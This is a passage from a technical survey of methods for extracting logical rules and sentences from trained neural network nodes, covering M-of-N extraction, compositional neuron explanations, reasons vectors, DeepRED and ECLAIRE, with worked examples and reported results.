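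Averaging can also make a node's sentence both miss cases where the node is on and include cases where it is off. A node with weights 3, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2.5 is on exactly when its first input is on. If all three weights become 5/3, the sentence is again "at least two of three". It misses the case where only the first input is on and wrongly includes the case where only the other two are. The M-of-N algorithm can therefore produce incorrect rules and miss correct ones, but it is much faster than subset search. Towell and Shavlik describe its running time as approximately cubic in the number of inputs per node, compared with exponential for subset search, although they can't analyse the retraining step precisely.

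### Results on DNA sequences and imaginary robots

Towell and Shavlik tested both programs on their two molecular-biology problems. The promoter data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other DNA sequences, each 57 nucleotides long, which gave the network 228 binary inputs. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the points in a DNA sequence where the cell removes a stretch it doesn't need for making a protein. The data for this problem consisted of 1,000 examples, each 60 nucleotides long. The networks started from rules based on the biological literature, which classified poorly. The rules got half of the promoter examples right, because they rejected every promoter, and 61% of the splice-junction examples.

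On held-out promoter examples, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than SUBSET's rules, and also more accurate than the rules from three programs that learn or revise rules directly. They were statistically indistinguishable from the networks. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules were about as good as the networks and two of the direct methods (the third could not handle the problem), while SUBSET's rules were much worse. The figures for fidelity are for training examples:

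| Problem | Method | Agreement with the network | Agreement when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 24% |
| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 31% |

The M-of-N rules for promoters reproduced almost all of the network's correct answers on these examples but only a tenth of its mistakes (last column). Because there are only two possible answers, the rules were right whenever they disagreed with a wrong network. This helps someone who wants a better classifier, but an auditor who studied the rules to find out where the network fails would miss most of the failures.

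Towell and Shavlik think the extracted rules can be more accurate than the network because the algorithm removes small weights. During training, a network can pick up accidental patterns through many such weights. Consistent with this, an earlier version of the promoter rules was more accurate than the networks, but the advantage disappeared after a change in training reduced overfitting. The rules can therefore gain accuracy by describing the network less faithfully.

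SUBSET's rule sets were much longer than the M-of-N sets. SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The M-of-N sets had fewer rules than the original expert rules, and about as many conditions. Towell and Shavlik print one set of promoter rules in full. It has only nine rules, extracted from a network with about 3,000 connections, but five of them still contain weighted sums, and Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky".

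A biologist could still learn something from the extracted rules. The original rules required every listed nucleotide to match, whereas the extracted ones accepted a partial match. The network had also learned to ignore a group of expert rules about the twist of the DNA helix. Two of the direct methods also made little or no use of those rules, which suggests that the problem was with the rules and not the extraction.

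The MONK's problems allowed a cleaner test because the correct rules are known. In the first problem, the answer is yes if the robot's head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In the second, the answer is yes if exactly two of six conditions hold, such as a round head, a smile and a red jacket. Writing the second rule as a list of conjunctions takes 15 rules with six conditions each. Written in M-of-N form, it is "at least two of the six, and not at least three". El Mekkaoui and colleagues also count "exactly M of N" as an M-of-N rule, but no single threshold node can compute it from the six conditions, because a third true condition would have to switch the node off.

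Towell and Shavlik damaged the correct rules in various ways, built a network from each damaged version, and trained it on larger and larger subsets of the 432 robots. For the first problem, the M-of-N algorithm recovered the original rules from four of the five damaged versions and added some useless conditions in the fifth. For the second, it found the correct rules whenever the network could learn the task, but in seven of 15 versions the network couldn't learn its training examples. In all but one of the successful cases, the extracted rules needed fewer training examples than the network to classify every robot correctly.

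All these networks began as sets of rules, so their weights had a clear structure before training. Towell and Shavlik report that training such networks tends to leave the weights in loose clusters, and they expect extraction to be much harder for networks of arbitrary design. Their results give little indication of how much error the averaging would cause in a network that started from random weights. Odense, whose method for convolutional networks also uses M-of-N rules, had to address that question for much larger layers.

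### Templates, ordered inputs and decision diagrams

Template matching is an alternative to clustering for finding M-of-N rules. Alexander and Mozer (1995), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, compare a node's weights with templates, each of which is the pattern of weights the node would have if it computed a particular logical expression. The expression with the closest template becomes the node's sentence.

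For 0/1 inputs, a simple template for "at least M of N" has the same weight p on each of the N listed inputs, zero on all others, and a threshold of (M − ½)p. One can then adjust p to bring the template as close as possible to the actual weights and threshold. For h1, which has weights 3, 2 and 2 and threshold 4, the best template is "at least two of a, b, c" with p ≈ 2.48, at a squared distance of 0.81. The next best is "all three", at 1.76, and "a and b" is at 4.53. Matching against these templates thus leads to the same mistake as averaging. The exact sentence is a nested M-of-N expression, two of {a, at least one of {b, c}}, which the simple templates don't cover. Alexander and Mozer also consider nested expressions of this kind.

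Weights that match closely can still produce different outputs, because a tiny change in a weight can change a node's output if some sum lies close to the threshold. A large change may also have no effect. The method doesn't guarantee that the rules are correct or complete unless someone checks the chosen sentence against the node afterwards.

*Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) presents a method designed mainly for soundness. The method partially orders the possible input patterns and uses that order to skip part of the search. The order helps because, as with h1, turning on more inputs can't switch off a node whose weights are all positive.

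For a class of networks they call "regular", Garcez and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound and complete, even though it only queries the network as a whole. Other networks must be split into regular parts. The algorithm extracts rules from each part and combines them in a way that preserves soundness, but the completeness claim no longer applies. Mayer-Eichberger, summarising the group's work, says that both properties are lost on arbitrary networks. In their 2001 paper, however, Garcez and colleagues claim to prove soundness for the general case, so the summary seems too harsh, at least for the version of the algorithm in that paper.

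A method that is sound but incomplete is often acceptable. If it extracts the rule "if a and b, then the node is on", the node is on for every input with a and b on, even if the method missed many other rules.

Decision diagrams avoid the choice between a long exact sentence and a short approximate one, at least for some nodes. A decision diagram is a flowchart that tests the inputs one at a time in a fixed order. Branches come together again whenever the remaining tests would have the same result. For h1 it needs only three tests:

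- Is a on? If not, h1 is off.
- If a is on, is b on? If so, h1 is on.
- If b is off, is c on? If so, h1 is on, and otherwise it is off.

For "at least 10 of 20", only the number of active inputs among those tested so far matters. Two branches with four active inputs among the first seven can therefore merge, even if the four differ. The answer is settled once ten inputs are on or eleven are off. The diagram therefore needs 10 × 11 = 110 tests, instead of 184,756 conjunctions.

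The diagram gives the correct answer for every input. Swapping the "on" and "off" labels at its ends gives a diagram for when the node is off, which can't be done with a list of conjunctions. The diagram's size depends on the weights. If they are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to W, at most W + 1 different sums can occur after each test, so a node with n inputs needs at most n(W + 1) tests. With arbitrary real weights, nearly all the partial sums can be different, and for some threshold nodes no order of the inputs gives a small diagram. The diagram for "at least 10 of 20" has 110 tests, which a computer can handle well, but most people would rather read the phrase.

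### Features spread over several nodes

An exact sentence for a node may not help if the network doesn't use that node for a single purpose. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) suggest that networks often use several nodes at once to compute a logical condition. They call the set of nodes that compute a condition its code, and they look for codes in the weights, mainly by checking whether each weight is positive, negative or zero.

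The basic example is a layer of ReLU nodes that computes three conditions, including x₃ ∧ x₆. The inputs x₃ and x₆ both have weight 1 on nodes 4 and 10 and weight 0 on all the others. Nodes 4 and 10 each compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is positive only if both inputs are on, so each node represents the conjunction. A reader can find this conjunction in the weight matrix by noticing that columns 3 and 6 are identical.

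The arrangement is useful when different conditions share nodes. Four nodes can be paired in six ways, so a layer of four nodes could compute six conjunctions, each of two separate inputs, by assigning each conjunction its own pair of nodes. Each node then helps compute three conjunctions, so it has six inputs with weight 1 and a bias of −1. Its exact sentence is "at least two of these six inputs". Fifteen pairs of inputs satisfy that sentence, but only three are conjunctions the layer is meant to compute.

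If only two inputs are on, the layer as a whole is unambiguous, because two inputs that belong together switch on both nodes of their code and any other two switch on at most one node. With three inputs on, false positives are possible. For instance, one input from each of the codes {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} will switch on nodes 1, 2 and 3, although no conjunction is true. This is a small case of superposition. A node-by-node method would find the correct sentence for all four nodes, but a reader of those sentences could still miss the six conditions.

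Adler and colleagues trained networks on Boolean formulas, mostly with a single hidden layer, and found codes of this type in the trained weights much more often than chance would produce. The formulas included

- an "or" of several conjunctions, with or without negated inputs,
- a plain "or" of inputs, and
- an "and" of several disjunctions, which the network turned into something like the first type by using negations.

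They also tried a one-dimensional version of an image-recognition task. For two of the tasks, the conjunctions without negations and the one-dimensional images, they extracted all the codes and the computations from the weights alone. For the others, they showed that codes are present but didn't claim a full extraction. They described their work on networks with an added embedding layer or several outputs as preliminary.

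As the formula grows, the network eventually can't fit in the codes without too much overlap, and its accuracy breaks down. The network doesn't appear to switch to another way of computing the formula.

The approach lacks the guarantees of soundness and completeness that an exact search has. Overlapping codes interfere with each other, and trained networks use what Adler and colleagues call soft Boolean logic, in which the values and thresholds are real numbers rather than exactly 0 and 1. The researchers also knew which conjunctions to look for in the weights because they had chosen the formulas themselves, but nobody knows this in advance for a network trained on photographs or text.

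## Writing a hidden node's sentence from its activity

When a node has too many weights to give a readable sentence, an analyst can ignore them, run the network on a set of inputs, record when the node is active, and search for the formula that best matches the record. The result depends on the inputs chosen.

For h1, only a ∧ (b ∨ c) and formulas equivalent to it fit all eight rows of the table. If the data lack the row in which a is off and b and c are on, then "at least two of a, b, c", the sentence that averaging the weights produced, fits the other seven rows equally well. Each missing row doubles the number of Boolean functions that fit perfectly. With thirty binary inputs, even a million different examples leave nearly all the rows missing, so the search's built-in bias, usually toward short formulas, determines which of the fitting formulas it returns.

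The choice doesn't matter if a domain constraint rules out the missing row, but if the row is missing only because the sample was too small or one-sided, "at least two" is wrong, and a new input could show it. A rare row is almost as much of a problem as a missing one. If it makes up one example in a thousand, the wrong sentence still has a fidelity of 99.9%, and a search that tolerates a little noise may choose it.

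### Matching a node with human concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) applied this approach to the 512 nodes in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises types of scene in photographs. A convolutional node applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it has a map of values, one for each position. Mu and Andreas enlarged each map to the size of the image and counted the node as active at a pixel if its value there was among the top 0.5% of its values over all images. This gives a mask, a grid of zeros and ones. The atoms are also masks, based on images in which people had marked the pixels that show water, a house, the colour blue and so on, for 1,105 concepts.

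Mu and Andreas compared a formula's mask with the node's mask using intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Fidelity would be useless here because a formula that is never true matches the node on 99.5% of pixels, even though its IoU is 0. Over all eight rows, "at least two of a, b, c" has an IoU of 3/4 with h1.

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives an example with six pixels and three concepts, here called p, q and r. The last two rows of the table combine the concepts.

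| | Pixel 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU with the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| node | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| p | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| r | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| p ∧ q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| (r ∧ ¬p) ∨ q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

With over a thousand concepts, nobody can try every combination, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. The search starts with the single concepts that score best, extends each with every other concept using "and", "or" and "not", keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats. In the six-pixel example, a beam search that kept only three formulas would miss the best formula in the table. The three best pairs are p ∧ q, p ∨ r and q ∨ r, and no extension of them scores above 2/3. The pair r ∧ ¬p scores only 1/3, so the search drops it before adding q.

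On the photographs, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, a clear improvement but still a poor match. If a formula's mask and a node's mask are the same size, an IoU of 0.099 means only about 18% of each lies inside the other. The longer formulas corrected some misleading labels. For one node, the best single concept was "bullring", while the longer formula listed pitches, courts and stadiums of many kinds, but not football fields.

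Mu and Andreas inspected 128 nodes by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Some of the meaningful formulas substituted for a concept that nobody had annotated. For example, one node was labeled "cradle or autobus or fire escape", all of which have vertical rails. A more complete vocabulary would have given a shorter and better sentence.

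They also examined a network that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Here the atoms were mostly the presence of particular words, and a node counted as active if its value was above zero. Many nodes matched crude rules. For example, one was active when the hypothesis contained "nobody", and its weights favoured "contradiction". This network tended to be less accurate when nodes with higher IoU scores were active (a correlation of −0.60), whereas in the image network the correlation was positive, at 0.31. A well-matched label can therefore mean that the node has learned a shortcut.

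### Labels that fit too well

A search through billions of formulas will find some that match a node by accident. In the six-pixel example, formulas of unlimited length over p, q and r can reproduce half of the 64 possible node masks exactly, so a node with random activity has a 50% chance of getting a perfect label. The best IoU also can't fall as the permitted length increases, because the shorter formulas remain available.

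Mu and Andreas scored their formulas on the same data used for the search, so the rise from 0.059 to 0.099 may partly reflect such accidents. They found that only 42% of single-concept labels were unique to one node, compared with 97% of labels with up to three concepts and 100% with up to ten. They took this as evidence of specialisation, but long formulas fitted to noise would also nearly all be unique. Scoring the finished formulas on new images would help distinguish the two explanations.

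Mu and Andreas tested the labels by constructing inputs from them. One node that contributed to the answer "swimming hole" had a label for water that isn't blue, and when they made the water in a photograph blue, the output of several networks changed to "grotto". In the sentence task, they changed the hypothesis that the ladies were cooking to the hypothesis that nobody but the ladies was cooking. The premise, about women preparing a meal, doesn't settle whether anyone else was cooking, but the network's output was "contradiction". The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that Mu and Andreas did not check whether their explanations are grounded in how the model works. The examples above partly answer this objection, but they are hand-picked, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating a label as causal proof.

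Another check is to run the search on untrained networks, whose weights are random. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) did this in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* and got labels such as "black or blue or grey", which are true somewhere in almost every image. They call these default labels. If a trained node gets the same kind of label, the label isn't evidence of what the node has learned.

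This mattered because they had extended the method beyond the top 0.5% of activity. They divided each node's non-zero values into five clusters, from lowest to highest, and searched for a separate formula of up to three concepts for each cluster. The lowest cluster had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest cluster. Yet in a network with ReLU nodes, 93% of the labels for the lowest cluster were default labels, compared with none for the two highest clusters, so ranking labels by IoU alone would have put the least informative ones first.

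For this reason, La Rosa and colleagues recommend using several measures together. One is the share of a node's activity that the label covers, and another is the share of the label's area where the node is active. A third is whether the node's activity stays similar when everything in the image except what the label describes is hidden. If a node labelled "water" also depends on the trees around the water, hiding the trees will change its activity.

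The clusters also showed that some nodes were weakly active for general things and strongly active for more specific ones, such as streets in narrower and narrower contexts. Others responded to a windmill, a closet or an amusement park depending on the level of activity. Over the whole range of activity, about 85% of the 128 inspected nodes responded to unrelated concepts, although La Rosa and colleagues call this judgement subjective.

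### Finding the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin use a search that finds the best formula of the permitted kind. For each unfinished formula, it calculates the highest and lowest IoU that any completion could reach. If the highest is below a score that another formula is certain to reach, the search can discard the unfinished formula and all its extensions.

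The method builds each formula by adding one concept at a time and uses each concept only once, so it covers only part of propositional logic. In the six-pixel example, (p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ ¬p) matches the node perfectly but uses p twice. Under these restrictions, the best possible score is 3/4.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared exact search with beam search on three image networks, using a set of 1,198 concepts that often overlap. Beam search missed the best formula, or found a different one with the same score, for 9%, 23% and 39% of the nodes. Where the results differed, exact search raised the average IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in the first network and by less in the other two. Exact search took about 96 minutes per node, roughly as long as ordinary beam search, while beam search with better estimates took about two minutes.

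Exact search removes the errors of the search but not those of the sample. It may even make overfitting slightly worse, since it finds accidental matches that a beam would have missed. One of La Rosa and Gilpin's examples repeats the problem with h1 in a real network. Beam search had labelled a node

(ball pit ∨ flower) ∧ ¬dining room

while the exact search returned

(flower ∧ ¬dining room) ∨ ball pit

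Both formulas have the same IoU because no image in the data shows a ball pit in a dining room. La Rosa and Gilpin consider the second correct, since the first includes an unverified claim that the node does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. But the second implies that it does, which is equally unverified. Someone would have to show the network such an image to settle the question.

The vocabulary also limits all these searches. They need images in which a person or another program has marked the concepts pixel by pixel, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that the method applies mainly to convolutional nodes.

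### Logical Information Cells

Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud (2021), in *Logical Information Cells I*, looked for nodes whose activity already works like a proposition. Their first task comes from a model of nerve cells in monkeys. An input is a movement in some direction, made by the eye (E), the hand (H) or both (EH). Each of 55 input nodes responds most strongly to a preferred direction, which can depend on what is moving. The network must identify both what is moving and the direction. The hidden nodes take values between −1 and 1.

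For each hidden node, Belfiore and colleagues plotted the activity in every direction, separately for the three actors. Suppose the activity is negative in every direction when the hand acts alone (H), but its sign varies for the other two actors (E and EH). Then "H → negative" holds, and by contraposition a positive value implies ¬H. Since exactly one of the three actors is at work, ¬H means E ∨ EH. A negative value doesn't rule out any of the actors.

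Several such nodes can identify the actor together. In one of their examples, three nodes have these sentences:

- node I: positive → E ∨ H, negative → E ∨ EH
- node II: positive → E ∨ EH, negative → H ∨ EH
- node III: positive → E ∨ H, negative → H ∨ EH

If all three are positive, only E is possible. Six of the eight combinations of signs leave only one possible actor, and the other two are contradictory. For example, if I and II are positive and III is negative, I and II together imply E, but III excludes it.

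Belfiore and colleagues observed that the contradictory combinations never occurred with real inputs, and call this a fundamental experimental fact. The result is less surprising than that description suggests, because they derived each implication from the node's activity on the same inputs. For any of those inputs, every implied proposition is therefore true of the actual actor, and propositions that are all true of the same case can't contradict each other. "Absence of contradiction" here means only that certain patterns of activity don't occur in the data. A contradiction would be possible on new kinds of input, but there they mostly saw the nodes stop having constant signs, which left no propositions to compare.

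The nodes changed with the number of hidden layers. The table describes the last hidden layer of four networks, all of which learned the task.

| Nodes in each hidden layer | Nodes with a proposition for either sign | Nodes that identify an actor only in some directions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| 50, 25 | 9 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 50, 25, 25 | 18 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| 50, 50 | 5 of 50 | 17 of 50 |

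With one hidden layer, the actor can only be worked out by combining nodes that are informative in different directions, whereas with three, groups of nodes identify the actor without reference to direction. Doubling the width of the second hidden layer from 25 to 50 nodes mostly reversed the progress, even though that network had slightly more weights than the one with three hidden layers.

The propositions did not always explain the network's success. When Belfiore and colleagues encoded the three actors as −1, 0 and 1 on a single output node, the network still classified them well, but the propositions in its last hidden layer were not enough to identify H. They say that what they saw in the layers did not explain how this network works.

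In a second task, the network took a red bar and a green bar on a line or circle as input and classified them as apart, partly overlapping, or one inside the other. With fewer than three hidden layers, the activity of many nodes varied in smooth waves with the bars' positions, a kind of Fourier analysis. With three hidden layers on the circle, the waves disappeared. In the last hidden layer, 15 nodes distinguished "apart" from the other two relations, and 10 distinguished "inside". No node represented "partly overlapping", which follows when the other two are false.

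The bar task also includes a good test for mistaken labels. The red bar was always longer than the green one during training, so "the green bar is inside the red one" and "the short bar is inside the long one" fitted the nodes equally well. When Belfiore and colleagues swapped the colours, nodes that had seemed to respond to green inside red responded to red inside green, so "short inside long" was the better description. The error rate rose from about 1% to 12% when they swapped only the colours, and to 8% when they also changed the lengths. Training on bars of varying length, where either colour could be longer, produced separate nodes for red inside green and green inside red.

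### Reasons vectors

The methods so far look for one formula per node, or one per range of activity. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, instead calculate how strongly a node's activity supports any proposition one cares to ask about. They choose a finite set of sample inputs, which they call possible worlds, and run the network on each. The list of a node's activations is its reasons vector. For h1, with the rows in the order of the original table, it is

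(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1)

A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. To score it, one starts with a probability for each world, multiplies that probability by e raised to the node's activation, and rescales so that the total is 1 again. Worlds in which the node is more active become more likely. The strength for a proposition A is

½ ln (odds of A afterwards / odds of A before)

where the odds are the probability that A is true divided by the probability that it is false. A positive strength means that the node's activity supports A, and a negative one that it counts against A.

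If all eight rows start out equally likely, the average of e^activation is (1 + 3e)/4, or about 2.29, over the four rows with a on, and 1 over the four with a off. The strength for "a is on" is therefore ½ ln 2.29 ≈ 0.41. The table gives more values for h1 and h2. Its last column uses the sum of their vectors, which is how Hornischer and Leitgeb treat a group of nodes.

| Proposition | h1 | h2 | h1 and h2 together |
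|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0 |
| b | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| b ∨ c | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| a ∧ (b ∨ c) | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0.15 |

For a node that is always 0 or 1, the highest possible strength is 0.50, and only the node's exact sentence reaches it. In the last column, the support for a cancels the support against a, and the exact sentence of the pair is b ∨ c. The output node is also on when b ∨ c is true.

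A node that represents several concepts needs no special treatment. If it responds to both cats and cars, its vector can have a positive strength for each. Adding the vectors of several nodes may show which concept they jointly support. But a node with positive strengths for two propositions doesn't necessarily represent two concepts. For example, h1 has positive strengths for both a and b, but it computes a single condition that involves them both.

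The result still depends on the sample. Without the row in which only b and c are on, "at least two of a, b, c" also has a strength of exactly 0.50 for h1. The exponential also causes a problem when activations are large. If one world out of 1,024 has an activation 10 higher than all the others, it receives over 95% of the probability after the update, so a single unusual input can largely determine the result.

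Hornischer and Leitgeb checked for such effects in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Strengths calculated from 1,024 training images were higher than those from 1,024 images the network had not seen, but showed the same overall pattern. They also trained the network three times from different random starting weights. Each output node strongly supported its own digit every time, but the hidden nodes that supported the digit 3 varied from one network to another. A hidden node's label therefore doesn't carry over to another trained network with the same design.

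In their other check, they changed the activations to see whether the output changed accordingly. For images of a given digit, they altered the 20 nodes, out of 128 in a hidden layer, that counted most strongly against that digit. For nine of the ten digits, the network then gave a different answer every time. Steering it towards a chosen digit worked less often, in about 60% of cases for most digits.

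Hornischer and Leitgeb repeated the test on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. They ranked its 21,504 internal positions using the 25 most positive and 25 most negative of 1,024 sentences. With so many positions and so few sentences, some positions would rank highly by chance, so they tested the highest-ranked ones on 500 different sentences. Changing ten positions in the last layer reversed 97.9% of correct "positive" answers and 98.6% of correct "negative" ones. This is good evidence that the ranking generalises beyond the sentences used to produce it. However, they report no comparison with ten randomly chosen positions, and the changes were large, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect came from choosing the right positions.

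## Combining sentences across layers

The output node of the small network has the sentence o ↔ h1 ∨ h2, which doesn't mention the inputs. Replacing h1 and h2 with their own sentences gives

o ↔ (a ∧ (b ∨ c)) ∨ (¬a ∧ (b ∨ c))

Both halves contain b ∨ c, so the right-hand side is equivalent to (a ∨ ¬a) ∧ (b ∨ c). Since a ∨ ¬a is always true, this leaves

o ↔ b ∨ c

The combined sentence b ∨ c does not contain the input a, although a has the largest weight in both hidden nodes. This is because a determines which hidden node switches on, but both have the same effect on the output node. The sentence gives the right output for every input, whether or not it describes how the network computes it.

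Substitution makes formulas longer when little cancels. If every sentence mentions ten nodes of the layer before, substituting through four layers produces up to 10,000 occurrences of atoms. Some functions allow no simplification. One example is a network that determines whether an odd number of its 16 inputs are on. It can compare the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. Each comparison of x and y takes three threshold nodes, whose sentences are x ∧ ¬y, ¬x ∧ y, and the disjunction of these two. The network makes 15 comparisons, so it has 45 nodes in eight layers, and every node's sentence has only two conditions.

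Each of the four rounds of comparison uses x and y twice, which makes the formula four times as long, so the final formula has 4⁴ = 256 occurrences of atoms. An equivalent list of if-then rules is far longer. Switching any single input changes the answer, so every rule has to include all 16 inputs, and the list needs one rule for each of the 32,768 patterns with an odd number of inputs on. The analyst could keep the 45 short sentences instead, but a reader would then have to follow the argument through hidden nodes that may not mean anything.

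### DeepRED and the multiplication of rules

DeepRED (2016) carries out the substitution with decision trees, which it learns from recorded activations. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, credits it to Zilke, who thought it might be the first rule-extraction algorithm for deep networks. It extends an older method for networks with one hidden layer. After an optional step that prunes less important parts of the network, it proceeds backwards from the output:

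1. Learn a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. Each path through the tree gives a rule whose conditions look like "h1 is above 0.5".
2. For each condition, learn another tree that predicts from the layer before whether the condition holds.
3. Replace each condition with the rules from its tree, and multiply out the result into a list of conjunctions.
4. Delete conjunctions that can't be true, and conditions that add nothing to the others.
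5. Repeat until only inputs remain.

On the small network, with all eight rows as data, the first tree can produce the rules "if h1 is on, o is on" and "if h1 is off and h2 is on, o is on". The other trees then describe the three conditions in terms of the inputs.

| Condition | Rules over the inputs |
|---|---|
| h1 is on | a ∧ b, or a ∧ ¬b ∧ c |
| h1 is off | ¬a, or a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c |
| h2 is on | ¬a ∧ b, or ¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ c |

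The rule about h1 alone becomes two rules. The other rule has two conditions with two descriptions each, so it becomes four conjunctions. Two of these require a to be both on and off, and the algorithm deletes them. The remaining two contain ¬a twice, and it deletes the extra copy. The final list is

- a ∧ b
- a ∧ ¬b ∧ c
- ¬a ∧ b
- ¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ c

These rules are correct for every input, but they still contain a. To reach b ∨ c, the algorithm would also have to merge rules such as a ∧ b and ¬a ∧ b.

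The multiplication in the third step makes the method slow. A rule with five conditions, each with six descriptions, turns into 6⁵ = 7,776 conjunctions before any deletions, and the remaining ones go through the same process at the next layer. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, note that DeepRED's running time can grow exponentially with the depth of the network and the size of the training set. A later version, REM-D, uses a better program for learning trees and saves memory by substituting each rule as soon as it is available. It is faster in practice, but its running time can still grow exponentially.

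### ECLAIRE

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid the multiplication by translating each premise as a whole. Their algorithm, ECLAIRE, has five steps:

1. Run the network on the training examples and record its answers.
2. For each hidden layer separately, learn rules that predict the answer from that layer's activations.
3. For each of these rules, mark every training example according to whether it satisfies the whole premise, and learn rules that predict the mark from the inputs.
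4. Keep the rules that predict "satisfied", and attach the original rule's answer to them.
5. Pool the rules from all layers. On a new input, the rules whose premises hold take a majority vote, and if none holds, a default answer applies.

In the small network, the premise "h1 is off and h2 is on" is true in the three rows where a is off and b or c is on. A tree trained on all eight rows to predict when the premise is true gives ¬a ∧ b and ¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ c directly. These are the same two rules that remained after DeepRED's deletions, but the tree never produces the impossible conjunctions. The saving is much larger for longer rules, because the numbers of rules from different premises are added together, and the numbers from conditions within a premise are no longer multiplied.

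With C5.0, a standard program for learning decision trees, the running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples and m the number of values in the widest layer. The layers don't depend on each other, so a computer can process several at once.

The tests covered six tasks: an artificial one, two on breast-cancer prognosis, two from particle physics and one on recognising letters. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran everything on a 2016 laptop and stopped any run after six hours. They report that ECLAIRE's rule sets were consistently more accurate than those of REM-D and an improved DeepRED, had fewer and shorter rules, and took orders of magnitude less computation. For each task, they tried several settings for the size of the trees and picked the best result, so someone using a single setting would probably do a little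 worse.

ECLAIRE is faster than substitution because it relates each hidden layer directly to the inputs and to the answer, without working out how one layer's activity produces the next. Rules from different layers can give different answers for the same input, so they need a vote. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare this pooling to a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees to reduce overfitting. Pooling may well give a good set of rules about the network as a whole, but it doesn't combine node sentences into an account of the computation.

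### When errors add up and when they cancel

Both algorithms learn from examples, so each node sentence may be wrong on some inputs. Suppose a formula combines ten node sentences, each right on 95% of inputs. If their errors are independent, all ten are right on 0.95¹⁰ of inputs, or about 60%. For fifty sentences, the figure is about 8%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the figure for ten sentences could be anywhere from 50%, if no two are ever wrong on the same input, to 95%, if all ten are always wrong on the same inputs.

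A wrong node sentence doesn't always make the output formula wrong. Replacing the sentence of h1 with the M-of-N rule that came from averaging its weights gives

o ↔ (at least two of a, b, c) ∨ (¬a ∧ (b ∨ c))

which is still equivalent to b ∨ c, because h2 is already on in the one row where the rule is wrong. Even b ∨ c would work as a sentence for h1, although it is wrong about h1 in three of the eight rows.

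By contrast, "a and exactly one of b, c" is wrong about h1 only in the row with all three inputs on. Because h2 is off in that row, the output formula is wrong there too. This sentence and the 2-of-3 rule both have a fidelity of 7/8 to h1, but only this sentence makes the output formula wrong. An analyst therefore can't work out the fidelity of the final formula from the fidelities of the node sentences, and has to compare that formula with the network.

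Errors that cancel at one output may reappear at another. Suppose the network had a second output node that switched on only when h1 and h2 were both on. In the real network, this node would never switch on. With the 2-of-3 rule for h1, the node's extracted formula would be ¬a ∧ b ∧ c, which is true for one of the eight inputs.

### Which layers have short rules

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) tested the rules for one layer at a time. They took the previous layer's values from the network itself, so mistakes in the rules for earlier layers couldn't affect the result. Their results show how well short rules can describe each layer under favourable conditions.

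For every node they chose a cut point, then looked for the M-of-N rule with the lowest value of

error + β × complexity

A rule's complexity depends on its length when written out as conjunctions. "At least 5 of 13" expands into 1,287 conjunctions of five conditions, while "at least 3 of 4" expands into only four conjunctions of three. Odense and d'Avila Garcez take the logarithm of the total number of conditions and scale it so that the most complex rule possible for the node scores 1. The analyst chooses β, and a higher value favours shorter rules.

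To limit the number of candidates, the search sorts each node's inputs by the size of their weights and only considers rules about the first N inputs. A node with n inputs then has about n² candidate rules. This finds the best M-of-N rule if the inputs vary independently, but may miss it if they are correlated. On small networks, the rules were about 0.6 to 3 percentage points less accurate than rules of similar complexity from CORELS, a program that searches for optimal rule lists. CORELS ran out of memory on a network with 25 hidden nodes for the promoter problem.

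One node in a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, shows the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. With no penalty for complexity, the best rule was a 5-of-13 rule. A mild penalty produced a 3-of-4 rule with about 1.7 times the error, and a heavy penalty produced a single condition with about five times the error.

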